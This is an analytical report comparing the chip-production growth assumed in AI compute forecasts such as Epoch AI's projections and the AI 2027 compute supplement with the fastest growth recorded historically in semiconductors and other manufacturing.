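# Chip capacity growth in AI compute forecasts compared with the historical record

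## Measures of chip output and growth

Companies train and run AI systems on accelerators, which are chips designed for huge volumes of parallel arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google and Amazon design their own. The supply of accelerators limits how large a model companies can train and how many copies of it they can run, so people who forecast AI progress usually forecast chip production too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has projected chip supply to 2030. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI systems overtaking human researchers in 2027 and relies partly on a table of yearly chip output. Economic models of an AI "takeoff", in which AI speeds up research and then the whole economy, also include an assumption about how fast hardware accumulates.

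Many of these assumed rates are very high by the standards of ordinary industry, so it makes sense to check whether factories have ever grown that fast for that long. The comparison is valid only if the forecast and the historical precedent use the same measure of chip output, because the same expansion can be growth of 15% a year in wafers or 120% a year in computing power.

### From wafer to accelerator

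Chip designers send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. In its factories, or fabs, TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print the finest layers. Each finished wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing, along with many that fail. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the share of dies that pass testing at 50–85% on advanced processes, with large dies failing more often than small ones.

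A logic die also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the logic and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. When a package fails, the die and memory inside it are lost too. Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before a finished accelerator ships and that packaging starts about eight weeks before it ships, so much of any quarter's sales reflects production in the previous quarter.

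According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, production "scales only as fast as the slowest link". At the turn of 2024 to 2025, that link was packaging, and the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) were taking 98–99% of all CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the tighter constraint. By the last quarter of 2025, the same four companies were taking 97% of the world's HBM by value.

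Phones, PCs and many other products use the same advanced logic processes as AI chips. The four designers' accelerators took only about 10% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, excluding networking chips and the ordinary processors that sit beside accelerators in a server. (Epoch AI's other estimates are 11%, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and 12%, in an analysis that assumes a longer lag between fab and sale.) A designer who wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them, but had almost no other buyers to outbid for CoWoS or HBM, because AI chips were already using almost all of both.

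### The output identity

The comparison with history rests on one piece of accounting:

**yearly computing output = wafers × AI share × good dies per wafer × performance per die**

Suppose fabs make a million leading-edge wafers in a year and 10% of them go to accelerators. If 40 dies per wafer pass testing and packaging, and each die has the computing power of one Nvidia H100 (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024), the year's output is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 40 × 1, or 4 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

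Epoch AI works backwards from the number of accelerators sold, dividing it by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield to calculate how many logic wafers the chips required. It uses similar formulas for packaging wafers and memory.

Because the formula is an identity, it holds whatever the bottleneck is. If HBM runs short, designers order fewer logic wafers, and the shortage appears in the formula as a lower AI share. The formula therefore shows how much each factor contributed to growth, but identifying which input was scarce requires looking at memory and packaging directly.

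The growth factors of the terms in the identity multiply. (A growth factor is this year's quantity divided by last year's, so 1.65x means growth of 65%.) If wafer production grows 1.15x a year, the AI share 1.4x and performance per die 1.35x, with yields unchanged, computing output grows 1.15 × 1.4 × 1.35, or about 2.2x a year. Output can therefore more than double each year while fabs expand at a rate that is ordinary for the chip industry.

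The amount of silicon going into accelerators grew about 2.2x in 2025, before counting any improvement in the chips themselves, because fabs produced more leading-edge wafers and accelerators took a larger share of them. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million leading-edge wafers worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a factor of 1.5. The accelerators' share rose from 7.1% to about 10%, a factor of 1.4. The wafer growth figure is the less certain of the two because Epoch AI infers wafer counts from TSMC's revenue at fixed prices per wafer, so a rise in prices would be counted as a rise in volume.

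Only the AI share has a fixed upper limit. If it started at 10% and grew 1.4x a year, it would reach 100% in just under seven years.

### Units that grow at different rates

The number of chips is one of the worst measures of output because chips keep changing size. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on computing power that accompanies *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to have about six times the raw performance of an H100. It would also contain about 2.4 times as much silicon area, which fabs have to supply, so the improvement per unit of area would be only 2.5x.

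Chip counts also depend on what is counted as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package has two, so buyers had received 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. Comparing the 6 million with an earlier count of H100s, which have one die each, would give a growth factor twice as large as the correct one.

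H100-equivalents (H100e) avoid most of this by adding up performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPU v7 count as 2.3 million H100e. Dean uses a slightly different measure, operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, which usually gives much the same ratios. Chip counts and H100e can grow at very different rates, even over a few months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of TPUs shipped through Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the mix shifted to a more powerful model.

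H100-equivalents (H100e) are based on chips' rated specifications, but running a model depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI's index, which includes these factors, puts growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing power. Both are defensible measures of compute growth, though they differ by a factor of nearly two.

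Capacity measured in gigawatts grows more slowly than capacity measured in H100e because leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, a 2.25x annual rise in computing power requires only about a 1.6x rise in electricity. Some power figures count only the chips' maximum draw, while others count the draw of the whole data centre, including cooling and servers, which is about twice as high.

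Dollars are the least reliable unit for measuring chip output. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI attributes roughly $20 billion of the increase to HBM. Newer accelerators carry far more memory, so a dollar spent on components in 2025 bought a different mix than in 2024. Customer prices also include the chipmaker's margin, and a higher margin can raise revenue without any increase in wafers. You et al. estimate that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make and has an effective selling price between $33,000 and $42,000 in the form most customers buy.

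Chip counts still depend heavily on revenue, because chipmakers rarely publish unit sales. You et al. at Epoch AI estimate Nvidia's and AMD's shipments by dividing revenue by average prices. For Blackwell through October 2025, this method gave 2.54 million GPUs, about 15% below Huang's figure of 3 million. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Growth rates are less affected, because an error of the same proportion every year cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, though an error that changes with each new chip generation does not.

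### Stock, flow and duration

Annual output is a flow, while the installed stock is everything produced so far that still works. If output grows by a constant factor g each year and no chips are retired, the stock approaches g/(g − 1) times the latest year's output and also grows by g each year. At 2.3x a year, the stock is about 1.8 times the latest year's output.

A rising stock of chips is poor evidence that production is still expanding, because the stock and annual output grow at different rates when output growth changes. Suppose output has been growing 2.3x a year and then stops growing. Factories still add a full year's output to the stock, which rises 57% in the first flat year.

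Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its estimate of the stock, reasoning that recent sales far exceed older ones. It counts chips that suppliers have delivered, including some not yet installed in a data centre. Total computing capacity from all major designers grew about 3.3x a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 data. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6x in 2023. These rates differ because the first measures the stock and includes the 2023 surge, while the second measures the flow of new capacity after that surge. The first may also be slightly too high because Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for all other designers, so the early stock is incomplete.

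Some sources give doubling times instead of growth factors. For a yearly growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, so growth of 2.5x a year means doubling about every nine months. The yearly factor between two data points is the nth root of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, where n is the number of years between them.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Growth over 3 years | Growth over 6 years |
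|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15x | 60 months | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 1.3x | 32 months | 2.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 1.65x | 17 months | 4.5-fold | 20-fold |
| 2x | 12 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 2.5x | 9 months | 16-fold | 244-fold |

The last column shows why duration matters. An industry that grows 1.3x a year for six years ends up 4.8 times its original size. One that doubles every year ends up 64 times its size and needs 64 times the machines, buildings and trained staff. A single year of very fast growth is weak evidence that an industry can keep doubling for six years. CoWoS capacity reportedly grew 2.5x between 2023 and 2024, from around 15,000 wafers a month. Six years of growth at that rate from that base would take it past 3.5 million wafers a month.

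A growth rate is ambiguous unless its period is stated. TPU shipments rose 65% in one quarter, and four such quarters would make growth of 7.4x in a year, not 1.65x.

### The AI 2027 table

Dean's table for *AI 2027* gives most of these measures for 2023 to 2027. The early years are estimates and the rest are forecasts. The yearly factors below are calculated from the table's first and last columns, which are four years apart.

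| Quantity | 2023 | 2027 | Total growth | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip area produced (in H100-sized chips) | 3M | 25M | 8.3-fold | 1.7x |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 2.4 | 3.6-fold | 1.4x |
| Computing output (H100e) | 2M | 60M | 30-fold | 2.3x |
| Installed stock (H100e) | 4M | 100M | 25-fold | 2.2x |
| Data-centre power | 5 GW | 62 GW | 12-fold | 1.9x |
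| Data-centre spending | $110B | $1T | 9-fold | 1.7x |

The third row is the product of the first two, since 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's performance density provide 60 million H100e. Adding the 40 million H100e already in place at the end of 2026 gives the stock of 100 million.

The averages hide variation between years. Between 2026 and 2027, chip area grows 1.56x, its slowest year in the table, while the installed stock grows 2.5x, its fastest. A reader who checked only the stock would wrongly conclude that growth in factory output was speeding up that year.

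Each row calls for a different precedent. The 1.4x in performance per unit of area depends on chip design and finer manufacturing processes, so it should be compared with past chip generations. The 1.9x in power should be compared with the history of building power plants and data centres. Chip factories have to deliver the 1.7x in chip area and sustain it for four years, but this is not the growth rate of wafer capacity. Dean estimates that leading-edge fabs expand by only about 15% a year and that AI chips take a larger share of their output. Packaging and memory lines have no comparable output to shift to AI chips, so there the 1.7x has to come mostly from new capacity.

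*AI 2027* also gives a higher growth rate than any in the table. Dean expects the leading AI company's computing power to grow 3.4x a year, because its share of the world's stock rises 1.5x a year while the stock itself grows 2.25x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a similarly narrow quantity, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers, which doubled every nine months as their owners installed more and better chips. One company can grow at such a rate by buying chips that others would have bought, without any extra production from the fabs.

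## The fastest documented growth in chipmaking and other industries before the AI boom

Past production figures are the obvious way to judge whether factories can supply the 1.7x annual growth in chip area that *AI 2027* assumes. The chipmaking figures below stop at 2022 because companies began buying accelerators in huge numbers in 2023, and the comparison needs growth rates from before the AI boom.

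In the best-documented years, the world's total fab capacity grew by at most about a sixth. But a single company, a new manufacturing process or a popular product has sometimes grown by half or more in a year, partly by drawing customers, engineers and floor space away from the rest of the industry.

### All the world's fabs

World wafer capacity grew slowly in the decade before the AI boom. IC Insights, a market research company, reported in *New IC Manufacturing Lines to Boost Total Industry Wafer Capacity 8%* (2018) that yearly growth had stayed between 2% and 8% since 2010 and averaged 4.8% from 2012 to 2017. Its *Record Amount of IC Capacity Forecast to be Added in 2021* (2019) gives an average of 5.1% for 2014 to 2019, and reports that the number of chips shipped rose 6.5% a year between 2000 and 2019. Chipmakers achieved about 86% of that growth in shipments by processing more wafers,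 while the number of good chips per wafer rose only 0.9% a year.

Fabs expanded faster in the mid-2000s. Chipmakers reported their capacity to a joint statistics programme called SICAS, and Semiconductor Digest (2007) published the quarterly totals. Capacity for integrated circuits rose from 1.45 million wafer starts a week in the third quarter of 2004 to 2.10 million three years later, or 1.13x a year. Growth was fastest in the last of those three years, at 1.16x.

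Fabs grew slowly in the 2010s partly because there was little demand for faster growth. When memory prices fell in 2019, for example, many manufacturers put off some of their planned expansion. The shortage of 2021 is better evidence of a physical limit, because customers wanted far more chips than they could get. Fabs ran at nearly 94% of capacity, and the industry spent 25% of its revenue on fabs and equipment, the highest share since 2001, according to figures from the research firm Knometa published by SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers. Yet capacity grew only 8.5% in 2021, according to IC Insights' *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% As 10 New Fabs Enter Production* (2022), which forecast 8.7% growth for 2022.

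Under that forecast, the industry would have added more wafers in 2022 than in any previous year, though the percentage growth was only about half that of 2006–07. A new fab takes years to build and equip, so much of the spending in 2021 could only increase production later. The episode therefore shows how little the industry can expand at short notice, and it might expand faster with several years' warning.

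World capacity figures for earlier decades are harder to find, but a long series exists for the silicon that chipmakers used. Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, compiled yearly totals back to 1960 at the market research firm VLSI Research. From 1970 on, the fastest five-year growth was from 1971 to 1976, when the area of silicon shipped rose from 1,042 to 3,020 million square centimetres, or 1.24x a year. The fastest single year was 1984, at 1.53x, but shipments fell 30% in 1985.

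Silicon shipments measure output, which can jump without new capacity. SEMI's count of silicon shipped rose from 6,707 million square inches in 2009 to 9,370 million in 2010, a factor of 1.40. Most of that growth was recovery from the financial crisis, and the 2010 total was only 8% above that of 2007. Silicon Semiconductor's *IC capacity nears 100%* reports that by the second quarter of 2010 chipmakers were starting 64% more wafers than at the low point in early 2009, while capacity recovered slowly. Similarly, in the smaller surge of 2021, wafer starts rose 19%, more than twice as fast as capacity.

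For this reason, a year of fast output growth after a slump is almost no evidence of how fast fabs can expand. One strong recent year that did not follow a deep slump was 2006, when silicon shipments rose 20%, from 6,645 to 7,996 million square inches, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments see growth for fifth consecutive year*.

### One company: TSMC

TSMC makes most AI chips and grew very fast in the 1990s. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that the company grew nearly 45% a year from 1990 to 1999. It doesn't say what grew, but the figure is almost certainly for revenue, since the same sentence goes on to give revenue and profit. The figure could therefore mislead as a measure of capacity growth. At that rate, revenue would grow about 28-fold in nine years, but the number of wafers could have grown much less, because TSMC was also moving to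 newer processes and from six-inch to eight-inch wafers, and an eight-inch wafer has almost 1.8 times the area and sells for more.

Wafer figures for the 1990s are less complete. The company history *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd* gives TSMC's capacity for six-inch wafers as 665,000 in 1993 and 1.2 million in 1995, which is growth of 1.34x a year. These figures exclude the eight-inch fab that TSMC was opening at the time, so total capacity probably grew somewhat faster.

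In 2000, the three largest foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs, planned even faster growth. TSMC, UMC and Chartered intended to raise their combined capacity from 4.30 million eight-inch wafers in 1999 to 6.77 million in 2000, a factor of 1.57, and to reach 2.16 times the 1999 level by the end of 2001 (Lineback, 2000, *Foundry expansions not expected to cause capacity glut*).

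These numbers were a plan made in April of a boom year, so they don't count as a record. World silicon shipments fell 15% in 2001, and in 2002 the industry's total capacity shrank for the first time. According to its timeline, TSMC also completed mergers with the chipmakers TASMC and WSMC around then, which would have added to its capacity but not to the world's.

A better-founded single year came a decade later. In December 2010 TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, said that the company's capacity for 300 mm wafers would grow 37% that year and that it would expand by more than 30% in 2011, as the Taipei Times (2010) reported. The first figure describes a year that was almost over, so it is close to a measurement, though it covers only TSMC's largest wafers. (TSMC's growth from 2014 to 2023 matters most for Epoch AI's projection of chip supply.)

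### One process generation

Capacity for the newest processes grows much faster than total capacity. In the third quarter of 2007, fabs could start 935,000 wafers a week on processes finer than 120 nm, 1.49x as many as a year before, while total capacity for integrated circuits grew 1.16x. The gap was wider in the year to the end of 2004, when capacity for processes finer than 160 nm grew 1.46x and total capacity grew 1.09x (Semiconductor Digest, 2005).

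The newest processes grew much faster than the industry as a whole because they received practically all of its net new capacity. The 2007 figures imply that these processes gained about 307,000 wafer starts a week over the year, while the whole industry's capacity for MOS chips, the type that includes nearly all logic and memory, rose by about 302,000. Total capacity on older processes therefore barely changed. An industry growing at a moderate pace can produce very fast growth in a small segment by putting all its new equipment there. As the segment's share of the industry rises, its growth rate has to fall towards the industry's own.

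In 2004 chipmakers also seem to have retired or refitted older lines. Capacity on the newest processes grew by about 159,000 wafer starts a week, but total capacity grew by only 126,000, so capacity on older processes must have shrunk by roughly 33,000. In net terms, about a fifth of the growth on the newest processes replaced older capacity.

Foundries had the longest run of fast growth at this level. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2003 that foundry capacity for processes finer than 180 nm had grown almost fivefold since 2000, by more than 600,000 wafers a month. That is about 1.7x a year for three years, from a base of roughly 150,000 wafers a month. It is the closest match in the older record to a forecast about chips that take a growing share of the most advanced wafers. But the increase equalled only half of all foundry capacity in 2000, so even if no older lines had been closed or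 refitted, total foundry capacity would have grown by only 1.14x a year.

### Memory bits and transistors

A fair comparison for forecasts in H100e needs a historical measure that, unlike these wafer figures, also rises when each square centimetre of silicon gets better. Two such measures are the number of transistors shipped and the total number of bits in all the DRAM (the working memory of ordinary computers) shipped. Hutcheson gives both, along with silicon area and the number of DRAM chips, so their growth can be compared. The yearly factors below are calculated from his totals.

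| Period | Silicon area | Transistors | DRAM chips | DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | 1.22x | 1.55x | 1.56x | 2.42x |
| 1980–1985 | 1.04x | 1.35x | 1.26x | 1.93x |
| 1985–1990 | 1.16x | 1.53x | 1.12x | 1.60x |
| 1990–1995 | 1.10x | 1.57x | 1.14x | 1.72x |
| 1995–2000 | 1.05x | 1.72x | 1.10x | 1.80x |

In the late 1990s (last row), the number of transistors shipped rose almost 15-fold in five years, from about 20 to 292 quadrillion, while the silicon area grew by less than a third. Chipmakers achieved this mainly by fitting 11.5 times as many transistors on each square centimetre, so the increase did not require a huge programme of fab construction.

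DRAM had the fastest long run of growth in chipmaking. Manufacturers shipped 25 million DRAM chips in 1975 and 971 million in 1984, an increase of 1.50x a year. The average chip's memory capacity also rose about 1.5x a year, so the total number of bits shipped grew 2.26x a year, or more than 1,500-fold over the nine years. In the same period, the silicon used by the whole chip industry grew 1.18x a year. DRAM could outpace the industry for so long because it started at only 2% of industry revenue, a share that rose to 10%.

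DRAM is a fairly close parallel to accelerators, which also have rapidly improving chips and a rising share of the industry. Its history also provides a rough precedent for the 2.3x annual growth in computing output in the *AI 2027* table. But that history doesn't show whether better chips and additional silicon can contribute in the same proportions again. A forecast that gets less growth from better chips needs more from additional silicon, and the silicon column in the table above never exceeds 1.22x.

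Transistor counts are an imperfect measure of computing power. Processors' clock speeds also rose in the 1990s, so the computing power shipped probably grew faster than the number of transistors. H100e is imperfect too, because a chip designer can raise the rate of 8-bit operations by devoting more of the chip to them. Hutcheson's DRAM totals are for the whole world, so they don't show how fast any one country's output grew. Japanese companies took the lead in DRAM in the early 1980s and Korean companies took it from them in the 1990s, so each country's output must have grown faster than the world total while it was gaining ground.

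### Factories outside chipmaking

Hutcheson's data include car sales from the Ford Motor Company's archives. Ford sold 10,607 cars in its 1909 financial year and 168,304 in 1913. Sales rose 16-fold in those four years, or 2.0x a year, with the fastest growth in 1912, at 2.3x. Growth slowed in the fifth year, when sales reached 248,307, and averaged 1.88x a year over the five years. Cars did not get radically smaller as transistors did, so Ford needed enough floor space, machines and workers to assemble 16 times as many.

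Ford's growth is strong evidence that a manufacturer can double its output every year for four years. It's weaker evidence about an industry, because Ford was one firm with one very popular product, whose average price it cut from $651 to $362 over those four years. The mature motor industry grew much more slowly. World production rose from 13.7 million vehicles in 1955 to 57.4 million in 2000, about 1.03x a year.

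The Second World War is the usual example given by people who argue that factories can grow very fast. US manufacturers delivered very roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is again growth of 2.0x a year for four years. These numbers are rounded, but they are good enough to show that the growth was comparable to Ford's. Aircraft also became heavier and more complicated in those years, so a simple count understates the growth in output. Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the war, are less useful for calculating a growth rate. US shipyards delivered the first of them at the end of 1941 and more than 2,700 by the end of the war, but the first year's total was so small that any growth factor calculated from it would be enormous and mean very little.

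Solar modules and lithium-ion cells are the best modern candidates for growth comparable to Ford's, since both went from niche products to mass production within a couple of decades. Comparing either with Ford would require yearly factory output in consistent units. For solar, people usually quote installed capacity, which doesn't measure yearly factory output.

Data centres themselves grew moderately before the boom. Epoch AI's 2024 report on whether AI training could keep scaling until 2030 cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which North American data-centre capacity grew about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, demand from data centres served by the utility Dominion grew 24% a year from 2017 to 2023.

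### Epoch AI's three comparisons

To show how unusual it was for the computing power used to train leading AI models to grow 4x a year, Epoch AI opens the same report with the peak growth rates of three technologies known for growing fast: mobile phone adoption (2x a year from 1980 to 1987), installation of solar energy capacity (1.5x a year from 2001 to 2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3x a year from 2008 to 2015). Over those periods, the rates compound to 128-fold, 38-fold and more than 4,000-fold growth.

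None of the three is a measure of manufacturing capacity. Mobile phone adoption counts the people who use a mobile phone, which depends on how quickly operators build networks and customers sign up. In 1980, commercial cellular networks barely existed, and electronics companies could make the few handsets that early subscribers needed without growing much.

Genome sequencing is even less like factory growth. The cost of reading a genome fell steeply after 2007 as much better sequencing machines came out, so laboratories could read many more genomes without a matching increase in the number of machines. If this has a parallel in chipmaking, it is the improvement in performance per chip. Sequencing also started from a very small base, since by 2008 scientists had sequenced only a handful of individual human genomes.

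Of the three, solar comes closest to a measure of manufacturing growth. Panels have to be made before they can be installed, so over nine years installations can't run far ahead of module production. But "capacity" here means the power that panels can generate, which rises when panels become more efficient and leaves out idle factories and unsold stock. As a rough proxy for module output, solar capacity's growth of 1.5x a year for nine years is impressive, though it is by far the slowest of the three.

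The comparisons suit Epoch AI's purpose. Growth in training compute combines more chips, better chips and longer training runs, so it is reasonable to compare it with other growth rates that combine several factors. The comparisons mislead only if someone reads 2x or 3.3x as a rate at which industry is known to have built factories.

### Small beginnings, converted factories and guaranteed buyers

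Almost any industry shows very fast growth when measured from early enough in its history. TSMC's annual capacity rose from 6,615 six-inch wafers in 1987, the year it was founded, to 1.2 million in 1995. That is 1.9x a year for eight years, faster than the company has grown since it became large. The chip industry as a whole grew even faster when it was new. Silicon shipments rose from 6 million to 373 million square centimetres between 1962 and 1967, or 2.3x a year, but the 1962 total equals the area of only about 8,500 modern 300 mm wafers.

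A rough check suggests that the chip industry's most dramatic growth of the 1960s came before it was big enough to be a useful comparison for AI accelerators. Accelerators used roughly 380,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, or 270 million square centimetres of silicon. The whole chip industry passed that level between 1966 and 1967, and its silicon shipments grew 1.29x a year over the five years after 1967. The check is only rough because a square centimetre of silicon was far simpler and cheaper to process in 1967 than it is now.

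US carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and turned to weapons, so part of the growth in aircraft production came from buildings, machine tools and workers that already existed. Leading-edge fabs can similarly switch from phone chips to accelerators, and chipmakers can refit an old line for a newer process. But each factory can be converted only once. After a company has converted every suitable factory, it has to build new ones to keep growing, so its earlier growth rate doesn't predict its later growth.

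The wartime manufacturers also had a customer who would take everything they could make and often paid for the factory. Chipmakers normally bear the risk of building factories themselves, so they have good reason to be careful. After the crash of 2008, they cut capital spending by 29% that year and 40% the next, and world wafer capacity shrank 6% in 2009. Customers can take on some of the risk. In mid-1995, for example, TSMC began offering customers long-term capacity in exchange for deposits, and it put part of the money into its fourth fab.

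Wartime growth is too generous a standard for an industry that has to worry about overcapacity. The 2010s, when chipmakers expanded cautiously, may be too strict a standard when customers are desperate for chips and willing to pay in advance. Growth above the historical maximum is therefore possible, but a forecaster who assumes it should explain what has changed, and a larger departure from the record needs a stronger explanation.

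### The maxima

The table gives the fastest documented growth at each level. To exclude growth from tiny starting quantities, it covers silicon area only from 1970, transistors and DRAM only from 1975, and Ford's cars only from 1909. It also leaves out expansions that companies had only planned and rebounds from slumps. The Ford and solar power rows are minimums for the fastest growth outside chipmaking, where a faster case may well exist.

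| What grew | Best single year | Best sustained run | Start and end of the run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World wafer capacity | 1.16x (2006–07) | 1.13x for 3 years (2004–07) | 1.45M to 2.10M wafer starts a week | Semiconductor Digest |
| World silicon area shipped | 1.53x (1983–84) | 1.24x for 5 years (1971–76) | 1,042M to 3,020M cm² | Hutcheson |
| TSMC, wafers of one size | 1.37x (2010, 300 mm) | 1.34x for 2 years (1993–95, six-inch) | 665,000 to 1.2M wafers a year | Taipei Times; *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd* |
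| TSMC, probably revenue | no yearly figures | 1.45x for 9 years (1990–99) | about 28-fold | Patel and colleagues |
| One process generation | 1.49x (2006–07, world) | about 1.7x for 3 years (2000–03, foundries) | roughly 150,000 to 750,000 wafers a month | Semiconductor Digest; Semiconductor Digest |
| DRAM chips | 2.2x (1977–78) | 1.50x for 9 years (1975–84) | 25M to 971M chips | Hutcheson |
| DRAM bits | 3.5x (1977–78) | 2.26x for 9 years (1975–84) | 41 billion to 64 trillion bits | Hutcheson |
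| Transistors | 1.9x (1996–97) | 1.72x for 5 years (1995–2000) | 20 to 292 quadrillion | Hutcheson |
| Ford cars | 2.3x (1911–12) | 2.0x for 4 years (1909–13) | 10,607 to 168,304 cars | Hutcheson |
| Solar capacity installed | no yearly figures | 1.5x for 9 years (2001–10) | about 38-fold | Epoch AI |

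## Epoch AI's 2024 projection of chip supply to 2030

In the Epoch AI report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) examined whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade. They considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays that build up inside very large training runs. They concluded that power would probably run short first and chips second.

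For chips, they first estimated how many the trend would require and then how many the factories could make.

### How many chips the trend requires

The starting point is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, basic steps of arithmetic) to train. Six years of growth at 4.1x a year multiplies that by about 4,750, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, or about 10,000 times what GPT-4 took.

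At its peak, an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 40% of that peak and train for six months. Each chip then contributes about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and the whole run needs about 16 million H100e, which Epoch AI rounds to "almost 20M". It also assumes that one AI company can get at most about 20% of the world's production, so the world has to make about 100 million H100e.

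The figure of 100 million makes more sense as the installed stock of chips than as annual output, even though Epoch AI calls it "manufacturing capacity". Epoch AI's supply model adds up production over the years, and a company can train on any working chip it owns, whatever year it was made.

If the 100 million H100e is a total stock, reaching it requires less growth in die production than it might seem. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and it assumed that each year's new chips would perform 44% better than the last year's. If factories made 2 million H100e in 2024, on top of the roughly 2.5 million that already existed, the stock would reach 100 million by the end of 2030 with only 14% more dies each year. Reaching it by the end of 2029 would take 30% more each year. Even if the 100 million is annual output, die production would need to grow only 33% a year.

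### Why 30–100% a year

The projection starts from a much higher growth rate for chip supply. Epoch AI saw an 80% chance that the number of accelerator dies would grow between 30% and 100% a year until 2030. It based this range partly on what suppliers planned to build and partly on what they expected to sell.

TSMC's plans for CoWoS packaging are the firmest evidence. The company planned to increase capacity from 14,000–15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to 33,000–35,000 a year later, and then by 60% a year through 2026. Two years of 60% growth would bring capacity to about 87,000 wafers a month. TSMC had also opened a packaging plant in 2023 that could eventually handle up to 83,000 wafers a month, though Epoch AI didn't know when it would reach full capacity.

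These plans stop at 2026, so the projection assumes that recent growth continues for the remaining four years. Growth of 60% a year until the end of 2030 would bring CoWoS capacity to about 570,000 wafers a month, almost 40 times the December 2023 level. Epoch AI acknowledged that by then chipmakers might need a different packaging process and new production lines for it.

The evidence on memory is similar. HBM makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and they expected to ship two to three times as much in 2024 as in 2023. Much of that increase came from converting existing lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. For the longer run, SK Hynix projected 60% annual growth in HBM demand, which Epoch AI thought probably meant revenue. An analyst firm projected 45% annual growth in volume from 2023 to 2028.

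The sales forecasts are in dollars, so they have to be adjusted for price increases to estimate growth in the number of GPUs. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year for five years. Its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) had been rising about 5 percentage points a year, and investors expected price increases to keep pushing it up. Epoch AI therefore estimated that the number of GPUs would grow only about 35% a year.

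The formula in Epoch AI's footnote doesn't quite produce that number. It subtracts the rise in margin from the growth in revenue, which gives 45%. A fuller calculation gives about 36%, which is closer. If a chip costs the same to make while the margin rises from 45% to 50%, its price rises 10%, so revenue growth of 1.5x means volume growth of 1.5 / 1.1, or 1.36x.

This correction probably should not apply every year. TSMC's operating margin was 45.7% in 2024, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), so adding 5 points each year would take it above 75% by 2030. The margin rose 5.1 points in 2025, but on the call recorded in AllMind AI's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, TSMC attributed that year's higher gross margin mainly to fuller use of its fabs and to lower costs. If much of a margin increase comes from sources other than higher prices, subtracting all of it understates volume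 growth. The 35% is therefore probably a conservative estimate for a given revenue forecast.

AMD gave a higher forecast, expecting sales of data-centre chips to grow 70% a year through 2027. Epoch AI converted this to about 60% a year in volume. It noted that this was close to the planned growth in packaging and memory, and treated the agreement as a reason to trust the higher forecasts.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because suppliers plan their factories around the demand they expect. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC studies market demand closely before it commits to new capacity. If the demand forecast is wrong, the packaging plan is likely to be wrong in the same direction. In January 2026, TSMC raised its forecast for annual growth in AI accelerator revenue from 2024 to 2029 to the mid-to-high 50s per cent, according to a transcript on SemiWiki.

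### From dies to one training run

Epoch AI projects a median of 100 million H100e available for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. This counts only the chips one company could use at once, after its competitors have taken theirs and it has set some aside to serve existing models. The 100 million H100e in the requirement was a world total, of which one company would get a fifth. The median is therefore about five times the number of chips the 4x trend requires, and is enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

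Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. It assumed that the company with the most chips would devote 80% of them to training. At the start of 2024, that company was probably Google, with about a third of the total.

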